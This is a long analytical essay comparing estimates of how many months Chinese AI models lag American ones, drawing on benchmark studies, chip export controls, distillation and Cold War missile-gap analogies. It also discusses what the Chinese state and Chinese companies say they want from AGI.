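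| Source of the estimate | Date | What is compared | How | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | Dates on the ECI, averaged over days | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open-weight models and best models overall | ECI | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | ECI | 4 months |
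| DeepSeek's own benchmarks, as CAISI reads them | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own judgement, in CFR | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and the best models | Company's statement | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Nine benchmarks in five fields, some private | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | Similar method | About 6 months; 4 on hacking |
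| AISI | July 2026 | Chinese open-weight and American closed models, on hacking only | 70 tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and closed models | Personal judgement | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | Not stated | About 4 months |
| Epoch, in Tom's Hardware | Late 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Not stated | 6 to 7 months |

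The six and a half months of 80,000 Hours, an average across dozens of tests, falls in the middle.

### Why the numbers differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the figures cover different periods. Epoch's seven-month figure is an average over three years, including the long wait for a Chinese model to beat GPT-4. Its four-month figure for open-weight models covers only the first part of 2026. The two figures also cover different sets of models. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but Qwen3-Max isn't, and some open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, are American.

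The gap also depends on the task. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but four months behind on hacking, so the smaller number is more relevant to worries about cyberattacks. Neither number applies to web design, where Kimi K3 was briefly the best model in the world.

The same gap can sound quite different in points and in months. Epoch's eight-point gap for open-weight models is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. At 15 points a year, eight points is more than six months of progress, yet Epoch reports a lag of four months. The likeliest reason is that, as in the Gemini example, the gap in points is large just after a big American release, even though American models were at the Chinese level only recently.

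The lag in months can shrink without Chinese models getting any closer in ability, because the frontier is advancing faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the frontier has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. At the old rate of about eight points a year, a five-point deficit meant a lag of more than seven months, and at the new rate it means four. Mowshowitz makes the same point when he writes that Kimi K3 is fewer months behind than its predecessors "but the months are denser now". A shrinking lag in months is therefore not proof that China is catching up unless the deficit in points has also shrunk.

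Percentages are a worse measure of the gap. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a news report on the website ChinaTechNews, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that Chinese models' performance shortfall fell to 6 per cent in June, from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent in the year before. In October the state-run newspaper's article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent. But on the Artificial Analysis scores from later that autumn, the best Chinese model was 28 per cent below the best American one. The size of a percentage gap depends mostly on how hard the test is. If the test is so easy that both countries' models get nearly everything right, the gap will be tiny however much they differ on difficult work.

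### What the tests miss

Companies can tune their models to well-known tests, deliberately or by training on data that contains the questions. CAISI's private tests are the best check on this, and at first sight they suggest that DeepSeek's model was tuned in this way. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test made of real software bugs, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent, 5 points behind Opus 4.6 at 79. The gap was 16 points on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, where DeepSeek scored 44 and Opus 60.

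But the score of GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, fell in almost exactly the same way, from 73 per cent to 41. Either OpenAI tuned its small model to the public test too, or PortBench is better at telling a strong model from a middling one. The second explanation is at least as likely, so these results are better evidence that public tests overstate the ability of weaker models than that Chinese companies cheat. Either way, an estimate of the lag that relies on public tests will probably be too small.

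Some tests have also become too easy. In CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 and nearly every American model scored between 95 and 99 per cent on three sets of competition mathematics problems. GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one of them, 97.8 to 95.0, but scored 42 per cent on PortBench to Mythos Preview's 80. CAISI's method gives mathematics as much weight as any other field, though the mathematics scores now provide almost no information about which model is better. On the harder FrontierMath problems, Kimi K3 was a long way behind.

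Benchmarks are a poor measure of how dependable a model is. Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven of ten. Models from both countries can therefore carry out such an attack alone, but the American ones succeed far more reliably. The simulated networks are also easier to attack than real ones, because nobody defends them and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

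However, the practical lag on hacking may be smaller than four to seven months for an attacker who can keep trying, because DeepSeek V4 Pro is much cheaper to run than Opus 4.6. AISI estimates that one long run against a simulated network costs about $85 with Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with the American model. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

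The evidence is weakest on models that companies have not released. ChinaTalk's article on an American slowdown argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds about two months to Epoch's seven-month figure. The addition is a personal estimate, but its direction seems right. Outsiders know less about what Chinese companies keep back than about what American ones do. If a Chinese company or ministry had a secret model far better than its published ones, none of the methods described here would detect it, although it would be hard to explain why it had let its customers use worse models for so long.

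Finally, a lag in months measures how long ago American models were as capable as Chinese models are now. Chinese models will take the same time to reach the current American level only if both sides keep the same pace. AISI warns that its figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the big jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Three months later, Kimi K3 was still well short of the best American models, so nobody could give more than a minimum for the lag at that level of ability.

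Most of these errors make the published lag too small, because unreleased American models, tuning and easy tests all hide part of the American lead. For general ability at the end of 2026, a lag of six to nine months seems more likely than two or three. For short hacking tasks, four or five months is plausible.

### What analysts could see then and now

Chinese models are easier to examine than Soviet missiles were. American analysts could watch Soviet test flights in 1957, but they waited four years for photographs that showed how few missiles stood on launch pads elsewhere. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran the model on its own servers. The British and American testers published their first results on Kimi K3 within seven days, four days before Moonshot had planned to publish the weights. Closed Chinese models such as Qwen3-Max are harder to examine,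 but outsiders can still buy access and put questions to them. Epoch and the British and American governments use different tests, and all find that Chinese models are behind.

DeepSeek's flattering results resembled Khrushchev's boasts, but CAISI soon undercut them by running its own tests. DeepSeek also published a paper conceding that it was three to six months behind, which Khrushchev never did. Missy Cummings's worry that a rival could fake progress in AI is partly justified, since a company can choose which scores to publish, but it is much harder to fake the result of a test that somebody else writes, keeps private and runs.

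The reaction to Kimi K3 is the closest parallel to an American error of the 1950s. As at the Moscow air show in 1955, people judged a rival's overall strength from its best work on its best day. The bomber scare lasted until spy planes photographed the airfields a year or more later. The claim that China had erased the American lead was in doubt within a week and had largely collapsed within two months.

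Published estimates of the Chinese lag range from about two months to nine, a slightly wider spread in proportion than the agencies' estimates of Soviet launchers in August 1960, which ranged from 50 to 200 for mid-1961. The lag is also harder to measure, because months of AI progress can't be counted in photographs as missiles can. But the uncertainty mattered far more in 1960, because it affected which country was ahead. The United States would have only about 40 ICBMs in 1961, which put it behind if the Soviet Union had 50 or 200 launchers and ahead if it had the 10 to 25 that the agencies found later. In AI, the United States leads whether China is two months behind or nine.

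That makes the comparison weak as a claim about present capability. People who believed in the missile gap were wrong about which country was ahead. In the AI debate, careful people on both sides agree that the US is ahead and disagree about how far, and Qian can cite the same kind of measurements as the officials she criticizes. The comparison does fit the people she has in mind, who feel that China is winning whatever the tests show, because they are wrong about which country is ahead.

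The size of the gap still matters for policy. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a company that delayed its next model by two months would stay ahead under every independent estimate in the table, but one that delayed by six months would do so under only some of them.

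## How fast China could catch up

The missile gap was mainly a mistake about the future, which measured lags don't cover. Estimates of what scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap, the time Chinese developers will need to reach today's American level, depend on assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up its own development. Forecasters often start from industrial capacity, as analysts did in 1957, but they know much more about China's capacity than those analysts knew about the Soviet Union's.

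### Chips

ChinaTalk's article on an American slowdown also gives the 16-fold American advantage in computing power that 80,000 Hours reports, and attributes it to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. In that article, the figure compares the two countries' leading companies and includes the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP's own report of August 2026 puts the American advantage over China as a whole at about 10 times. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

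The American advantage in making chips is larger still. 80,000 Hours puts it at about 50 times in computing power, and IFP at 50 to 100 times. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. China also can't make enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need, and American rules have banned selling it to China since December 2024. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026. For the rest it needed stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes.

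China has more computing power than it can make because it gets American chips. 80,000 Hours expects them to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. IFP lists four routes:

- Chinese companies buy some chips legally. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, though Beijing told its AI companies to hold off in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. They also bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the limits in the export rules.
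- Smugglers bring in others. One network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth.
- Chip factories such as TSMC's and Samsung's may be making chips for Chinese fronts in third countries, because Washington does not enforce its rules against this.
- Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, which is legal and is the biggest route.

In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's most advanced chips in Thailand.

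Washington can narrow all four routes, whereas it could do nothing about Soviet rocket factories. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Late in 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting. Tom's Hardware cites reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity and that Zhipu has delayed releases for lack of chips. On 16 November Washington announced further limits on chip sales, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* in The Straits Times.

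Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee that Chinese start-ups lack capital as well as chips, so lifting the controls would not put them level with OpenAI.

ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* reports a projection by the new think tank of Saif Khan, a former White House and Commerce official. It found that if exports of chipmaking tools stopped today, China could be making roughly one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States in the mid-2030s. Washington has not adopted that policy, and the projection also assumes that Chinese toolmakers would fail to replace the imports for about a decade. That second assumption deserves some suspicion, because American officials once mistakenly expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb.

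### From chips to months

IFP converts the advantage in computing power into time. As ChinaTalk explains, it looks at how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, and finds that a 16-fold advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so what matters is how many doublings separate the two sides. Sixteen is four doublings, which makes each one worth about three and a quarter months:

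lead from compute alone, in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

By this rule, IFP's lower ratio of 10 gives the US a lead of about eleven months. If China lost all its American chips and the ratio rose to 50, the lead would be about eighteen months. The conversion is rough, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a 10-fold advantage with a lead of one to two years.

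On either conversion, Chinese models should be further behind than the six to nine months that most careful tests suggest, so Chinese developers are getting help from something other than their own chips.

### How much copying helps

Most of the argument about what that something is concerns distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. Developers often do this legitimately, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it (CNAS 2026). American companies object when a competitor does it without permission, which they call adversarial distillation. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic had found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five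 months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them.

Distillation saves computing power because a competitor can train on a model's successful answers without repeating the failed attempts behind them. Those failures use a lot of computing power in reinforcement learning, where developers set a model a problem, let it try many times and reward the attempts that work. American developers now use more than half of their compute for methods related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 per cent to 45.8 per cent.

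IFP used such experiments to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 months, half of the 13-month gap. 80,000 Hours compares that gain to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This matches the formula above, since a fourfold increase is two doublings.

After Kimi K3's release, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said on the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* that the American lead was six to nine months and would be closer to 18 without distillation. This implies that distillation shortens the lead by nine to twelve months. Khan thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without it, which implies a difference of less than six months. IFP's August report gives about seven months, which it attributes to an American industry estimate. These figures are not independent. Khan's think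 tank is affiliated with IFP, and Anthropic sells the models that Chinese companies are copying and wants Washington to stop them.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calls the effect of distillation "oversold". He thinks training on a stronger model's outputs is an efficient way to get a new model started on reasoning, but not the main source of Chinese progress, which would continue without it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reviews what Anthropic said the first three companies had used Claude for and judges the impact "very mixed". Much distillation is dull work, such as cleaning up existing data, that many models can do. Sasha Baker of OpenAI, whose company has reason to stress the threat, also said on the podcast that Chinese researchers would have very capable models without distillation.

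But a follower gains from more than distillation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs for its released models. The rest went to experiments, data preparation and other research. A competitor who learns which ideas worked can skip many of those experiments. ChinaTalk adds that specialised training data and practice tasks cost far less a few months after the leading companies buy them. It therefore suspects that following the Americans is worth a little more than 6.5 months to China, and that blocking distillation would remove only part of the benefit.

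American companies have begun trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attacks recovered its models' hidden reasoning 54 per cent of the time before the changes and 0.2 per cent afterwards. These are the companies' own tests, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Chinese resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Even when Claude's reasoning is hidden, a programmer using it can see every edit and test it makes. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

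Some Chinese executives also doubt that copying can put them in front. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it "difficult to truly surpass" Claude. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, similarly warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it only imitated. Both men think China would need a different method to overtake from the one that has kept it close, though neither says it can't overtake.

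### Talent, electricity and data

People who expect China to pull ahead usually point to some other resource. Qian asks whether an advantage in talent, electricity or data would matter before a slowdown ended.

More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China. But of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. The retention figure is better evidence about researchers who had already moved to America than about new graduates, more and more of whom stay in China, according to 80,000 Hours. That trend could matter a great deal by 2035, but it seems unlikely to be decisive within a year or two.

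Electricity is the strongest argument that China could catch up quickly. In 2025 China added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity. Chhabra, who does not advocate slowing the export controls, said that China was bringing seven to eight times as much energy online as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that the shortage of advanced chips still limits how much the rest can help AI, though cheap power does help China run less efficient chips.

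The shortage of power may matter more in the United States. IFP cites a projection that data centres could use 9 to 17 per cent of American electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 per cent in 2024, and new transmission lines take about ten years to plan, permit and build. If American companies had chips but not the electricity to run them, their advantage in computing power would stop growing, and China would gain without adding any power stations. This is a reasonable worry about 2030, but it does not support the claim that China's electricity will soon put it ahead of the United States.

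The weakest claim is that China must have more training data because it is a surveillance state with a billion internet users. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and the big Chinese apps keep their data from outside companies and seldom share it with each other. Raw text also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate that the first stage of training, which uses raw text, will fall from 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 to 7 per cent by late 2026. The later stages need specialised problems and examples, and Chinese laboratories still have to buy many of these.

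### The record of forecasts

Before 2025, the most common mistake about China's AI progress was to underestimate it. According to Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, people had seriously discussed the possibility that companies would spend $100 billion on a single training run by 2027. If scale decided everything, a Chinese start-up under chip restrictions should have been falling years behind. Early evidence fitted this view, since Chinese developers had needed 14 months to beat GPT-4. But DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI released o1.

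Commentators immediately made the opposite mistake and overestimated China. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's claim to have trained its model for about $6 million. Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, points out that people were comparing the computing cost of one training run with the entire budgets of American laboratories. He thinks R1 was impressive but not terribly surprising. The Sputnik comparison was apt in a way Andreessen may not have intended, because in both cases people took a real achievement as evidence of a general superiority that did not exist.

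A more careful forecast, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), was also wrong. It predicted in spring 2025 that China would likely match American model capabilities that year. In December, DeepSeek's newest model scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, while a model OpenAI had just released scored 152 and Google's best scored 154. The commentary's main argument, that America's real advantage lay in its total computing power, has held up much better.

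Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), published a few days later, put China three to six months behind. It said Chinese models might sometimes do better in particular areas but were unlikely to surpass American leadership sustainably by 2030. So far this looks right, though its estimate of the lag was slightly low. Kimi K3's brief first place in web design is the kind of exception it allowed for. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028 because it is short of chips. This has also been close, though it slightly underestimates the lag.

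In 2026 claims of parity returned. AEI quotes Stanford researchers who concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any US lead". According to *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026), one of the numbers in Stanford's report came from Arena, a ranking on which the gap between the best American and Chinese models had fallen from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. Yet the US government's testers soon put DeepSeek's best model about eight months behind. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Axios accepted that American companies might regain some of their lead but argued that China "has shown it can close the gap quickly". By late autumn the best Chinese model was 18 points behind on the ranking where Kimi K3 had come third.

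State of AI tracks a prediction that a Chinese laboratory will reach first place on a major general ranking. At its last update, Chinese models had entered the top five on Arena but had not taken and held the lead. In another testable forecast, IFP expects Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026.

These are only a handful of forecasts, and others may have done better or worse. Among them, the forecasts that extended the measured lag came closer than those based on how much money each side had or on one startling release. The predicted date of Chinese parity also tends to move back, as the predicted date for 500 Soviet missiles did.

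### A year at half speed

The measured lag can be projected forward only if conditions stay the same, and a deliberate American slowdown would change them. The following example uses round numbers for illustration and is not a forecast.

Suppose American companies lead by 6.5 months and then work at half speed for a year. They make six months of progress, measured at today's pace. If Chinese companies keep their own pace, they make twelve, and the American lead shrinks to half a month. If the Chinese pace instead falls by a quarter, because there is less to learn from American models, Chinese companies make nine months of progress and the lead shrinks to 3.5 months.

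The quarter follows from IFP's figures if copying always closes half of the gap. On their own chips, Chinese developers would start 13 months behind. After a year they would have made up six months, leaving seven. Copying would close half of that, so the Americans would lead by 3.5 months. If copying instead shortens the gap by 6.5 months, whatever its size, the Americans would lead by only half a month.

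| What copying is worth to Chinese developers | Their pace over the year | American lead after a year | Lead runs out after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed 6.5 months | Unchanged | 0.5 months | 13 months |
| Half of whatever gap their own chips leave | Down by a quarter | 3.5 months | 26 months |
| Nothing, because American companies block it completely | Down by about half | 7 months | 26 months |

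The first row can't hold for long, because a follower can't copy work that the leader hasn't done. This moves the answer towards the second row. But in the first row, a Chinese pace just 5 per cent faster than today's would erase the lead within the year. None of the rows allows for this speedup, which Chinese companies might achieve if they automated their own research while American companies held back.

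How fast China could catch up also depends on the kind of slowdown. ChinaTalk considers a rule under which American companies keep building at full speed but hold each new model for six more months of safety tests. Chinese companies would then get the models they learn from six months later. The gap between released models might not change much, and the gap between each side's best models, released or not, might even widen. The rule would not slow the frontier, so it would not satisfy people who want pacing for its own sake, but it would give testers more time without reducing the American lead much.

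The best evidence about the fraction should come from the defences that American companies introduced in 2026. If they really have cut the copying by more than 90 per cent, the next Chinese models should show how much it helped. But Washington tightened the rules on renting chips at about the same time, so either change could cause a Chinese slowdown. Comparing tasks would help to separate the two. MiniMax, which aimed at programming, accounted for about 13 million of the first 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported. If Chinese models fell behind much faster in programming than in other fields, lost copying would be the likelier cause, because a shortage of chips should hurt them in every field. ByteDance also offers a comparison, because the defences should hardly affect its models if its ban is real.

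Controlled experiments would give clearer evidence. OpenAI has trained copies of the same small model with and without a stronger model's exact reasoning, to measure how much the reasoning improved their hacking ability. Researchers could add a third group that sees no American outputs, and repeat the test with larger models to see whether the benefit grows or shrinks. The estimate of 6.5 months currently depends on a few results of this kind, extrapolated a long way.

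### Resources and capability

Forecasting China's AI progress from its power stations, its engineering graduates or its plan to lead the world by 2030 closely resembles the way analysts projected 500 Soviet missiles from factory capacity. The Soviet projection was wrong because the leadership chose not to order the missiles, though industry could perhaps have built them. In China's case the obstacle is supply, since companies are already trying hard to build better models and can't get enough chips. Abundant electricity is therefore weak evidence about Chinese AI, just as abundant steel would have been weak evidence about Soviet missiles if Moscow had been short of engines.

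Looking only at the scarce resource is better, but it has also misled people. Estimates based on compute alone put China about 13 months behind, while the actual gap is about half that. The Air Force's method exaggerated the Soviet force, but the same method applied to chips has made China look weaker than it is, so the American advantage in chips is not a sound basis for promising a comfortable lead.

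Vagle's comparison with the missile gap therefore applies to people who say that China's size, determination or electricity supply would let it overtake a slower America, but not to an official who starts from the measured lag and calculates that a year at half speed could reduce it to between half a month and three and a half months. That official could still be wrong about the fraction, but the next few Chinese models would provide evidence to correct the calculation.

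## What China wants, and the charge of mirror-imaging

Forecasts of when China might catch up usually assume that Chinese companies will keep competing much as they do now. Those forecasts would be wrong if Beijing put building AGI ahead of almost everything else, and testing Chinese models would give no warning of that decision. Americans therefore also argue about what Beijing wants, and often accuse each other of mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival reasons as you do and wants what you want.

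Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, gave the standard warning against mirror-imaging in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts mirror-image when they fill a gap in their knowledge by assuming that a foreign government will act as the American one would in its place. In 1977, for example, American agencies saw evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because they thought Pretoria had no enemy against whom a bomb would be useful. South Africa went on to build six bombs. Heuer accepted that an analyst with no insight into a government's thinking may have no better method, but he thought nobody should put much confidence in the result.

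The strategist Ken Booth had complained more broadly in *Strategy and Ethnocentrism* (1979) that strategists are bound by their own culture and project its assumptions onto other countries. He recommended studying the particular country and its history, since general theories of rational behaviour tend to reflect the theorist's own culture.

In the South African case the mistake made a country look less dangerous than it was. It can also make a country look more dangerous, as Belfield's account of the first atomic bomb in *Are you really in a race?* illustrates. German scientists had split the uranium atom first, and the physicists who pressed for an American bomb saw no reason why Hitler would not build one. Both sides knew the same physics, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against a bomb. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, and the German physicists thought it would take three or four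 years, too late to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

### The same charge from both sides

Daniel Ellsberg concluded from the 1961 estimate that he and his colleagues had misread Khrushchev, and that their assumptions about his aims were "entirely in question". They had assumed the Soviets were like the Nazis, not like Americans, so their error was not strictly mirror-imaging. The official estimates came close to it, though, because the agencies based their figures for the Soviet force partly on what a planner in Moscow would need to destroy American bases.

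The opposite mistake followed within a few years. In 1965 Robert McNamara, still defence secretary, told an interviewer that the Soviets had decided they had lost the race in missile numbers and were not trying to compete. That would have been a sensible choice for anyone who believed, as McNamara increasingly did, that more missiles would add little to either side's security. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

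Critics of the CIA remembered this. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, draw its own conclusions from the agencies' secret evidence. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet objectives. Its report, since declassified, accused the CIA of mirror-imaging. Many Americans believed that nobody could win a nuclear war and that each side needed only enough weapons to retaliate. The panel thought the CIA had assumed that Moscow believed this too. It also thought that analysts relied too much on satellite photographs and neglected Soviet military writings, which treated nuclear war as something a country could prepare to fight and win. The panel concluded that Moscow wanted superiority and that the agencies had consistently underestimated the threat.

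Team B's specific forecasts did badly. The panel expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 of their new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but Anne Hessing Cahn, who studied the episode, found that they had about 235. The panel looked for Soviet systems that could detect submarines without using sound. It found no evidence of them, called this difficult to understand, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some. The CIA's representative on the 1958 missile committee had explained a pause in Soviet tests in much the same way. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, later wrote that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong.

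The panel's general point, that the Soviets did not think like American strategists, was somewhat more accurate. Soviet officers did plan to fight a nuclear war, and they had not adopted the American theory of deterrence. But John Hines and colleagues, who interviewed former Soviet officers and officials for the Pentagon, concluded in 1995 that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated how much the fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. Pipes was wrong about much of what he inferred from the difference between Soviet and American thinking.

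Team B's record shows the limits of accusing someone of mirror-imaging. An analyst who stops assuming that Moscow thinks like Washington still has to find out how Moscow thinks. Pipes's panel trusted its own reading of Russian doctrine over the evidence about weapons.

People can make either mistake about China. Some may assume that because people in San Francisco believe in AGI, Beijing does too. Others may assume that Beijing shares Western researchers' safety worries, or that Chinese AI is only a business.

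### What "AGI" means, and who "China" is

In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian argues that "AGI" has become a business buzzword in China, citing a Shanghai bar that calls itself the AGI Bar and jokes that it is "all about bubbles". She advises anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously to clarify first what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China.

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Transformer notes that it suggests a technology with many uses more than a machine that surpasses people. An American who sees "AGI" in a translated Chinese document may therefore read into it an ambition that its drafters did not have. But an official who did mean human-level AI would use the same term.

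It matters at least as much who is meant by "China". The Party sets the direction, and its Politburo, headed by Xi Jinping, would have to make any decision to sprint. The State Council and the ministries turn that direction into plans and budgets. The companies build the models, and their founders have ambitions that the Party has not endorsed. Observers who quote a founder as proof of Beijing's aims, or a ministry's plan as proof of a company's, can be misled even if the quotation is accurate.

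A Chinese analyst who judged the US government's beliefs by Sam Altman's essays would misunderstand it. Altman has predicted AGI within a few years, but Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea that it is imminent "a distraction".

### What the Party and the state have said

In Obsolete's translation, the State Council's 2017 plan calls for China's AI "theories, technologies, and applications" to reach world-leading levels by 2030 and for the country to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation. The plan aims for leadership of a whole field of science and industry and mentions AGI only in passing, among topics for mathematical research, so it is poor evidence that China plans to reach AGI first.

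The Party's leaders began to use the term "general AI" after ChatGPT's release. In April 2023 the Politburo said that China should attach importance to developing it and to preventing its risks. This is probably the best single quotation for the view that Beijing is interested in AGI. But it came in a long statement on the economy, and over the next two years Chinese policy mostly supported computing power, data and the use of AI in industry.

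At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi called the technology strategic and said it would lead a new round of scientific and industrial change. He called for a "whole-nation" effort, a phrase that recalls the programme under which Mao's China built nuclear weapons and launched a satellite. He stressed practical applications and did not mention AGI. Chinese leaders also use the term "whole-nation" for chips and other industries in which they want to depend less on other countries, though American analysts could read it as a call for a Manhattan Project.

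The clearest official reference to AGI is in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing released in March 2026. The plan says that China will "explore" paths to AGI. In the translation ChinaTalk quotes, the phrase ends a sentence that also encourages work on AI agents, robots and other kinds of AI. According to Transformer, the cautious wording means that Beijing has not committed to any approach. That seems right, though the reference goes a step beyond the AI Plus plan of August 2025, which mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence.

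The state planning commission has compared AI with steam, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the Party also takes a practical view of AI, as something that should serve its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. If AI is like electricity, a country benefits by using it well, and there would be little point in a desperate effort to have it a few months before anyone else.

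Beijing's behaviour over American chips is better evidence of what China wants than any of these documents. When Washington approved sales of the H200, Beijing prioritised protecting Chinese chipmakers over letting its AI companies buy the chip. A government that believed AGI was close, and that the first country to reach it would dominate the world, would have bought every chip it could get.

The Soviet Union waited for a better missile and later built a very large force, which suggests limits to what can be inferred from Beijing's choice. That choice is evidence against a Chinese sprint in 2026, but much weaker evidence about whether China wants to lead in AI once it can make its own chips. China's wish for independent supplies suggests that it does.

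### What the companies want

Some of China's leading developers do say they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr in 2023 and 2024 that AGI was the company's goal. He also said the company was short of advanced chips, not money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain and only a starting point. He said the final aim was superintelligence, which would improve itself and surpass people.

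In January 2026 Tsinghua University and Zhipu held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, the speakers included Zhipu's founder, Moonshot's chief executive and senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent. So it is also a mistake to think that San Francisco invented the goal of building AGI and that nobody in China shares it.

A founder's ambition matters only if he can fund it. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time it went public, including from the share sale, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Alibaba, which is much richer, promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Much of that will pay for data centres that rent computing power to ordinary businesses, and Wu had a commercial reason to describe it in the grandest terms.

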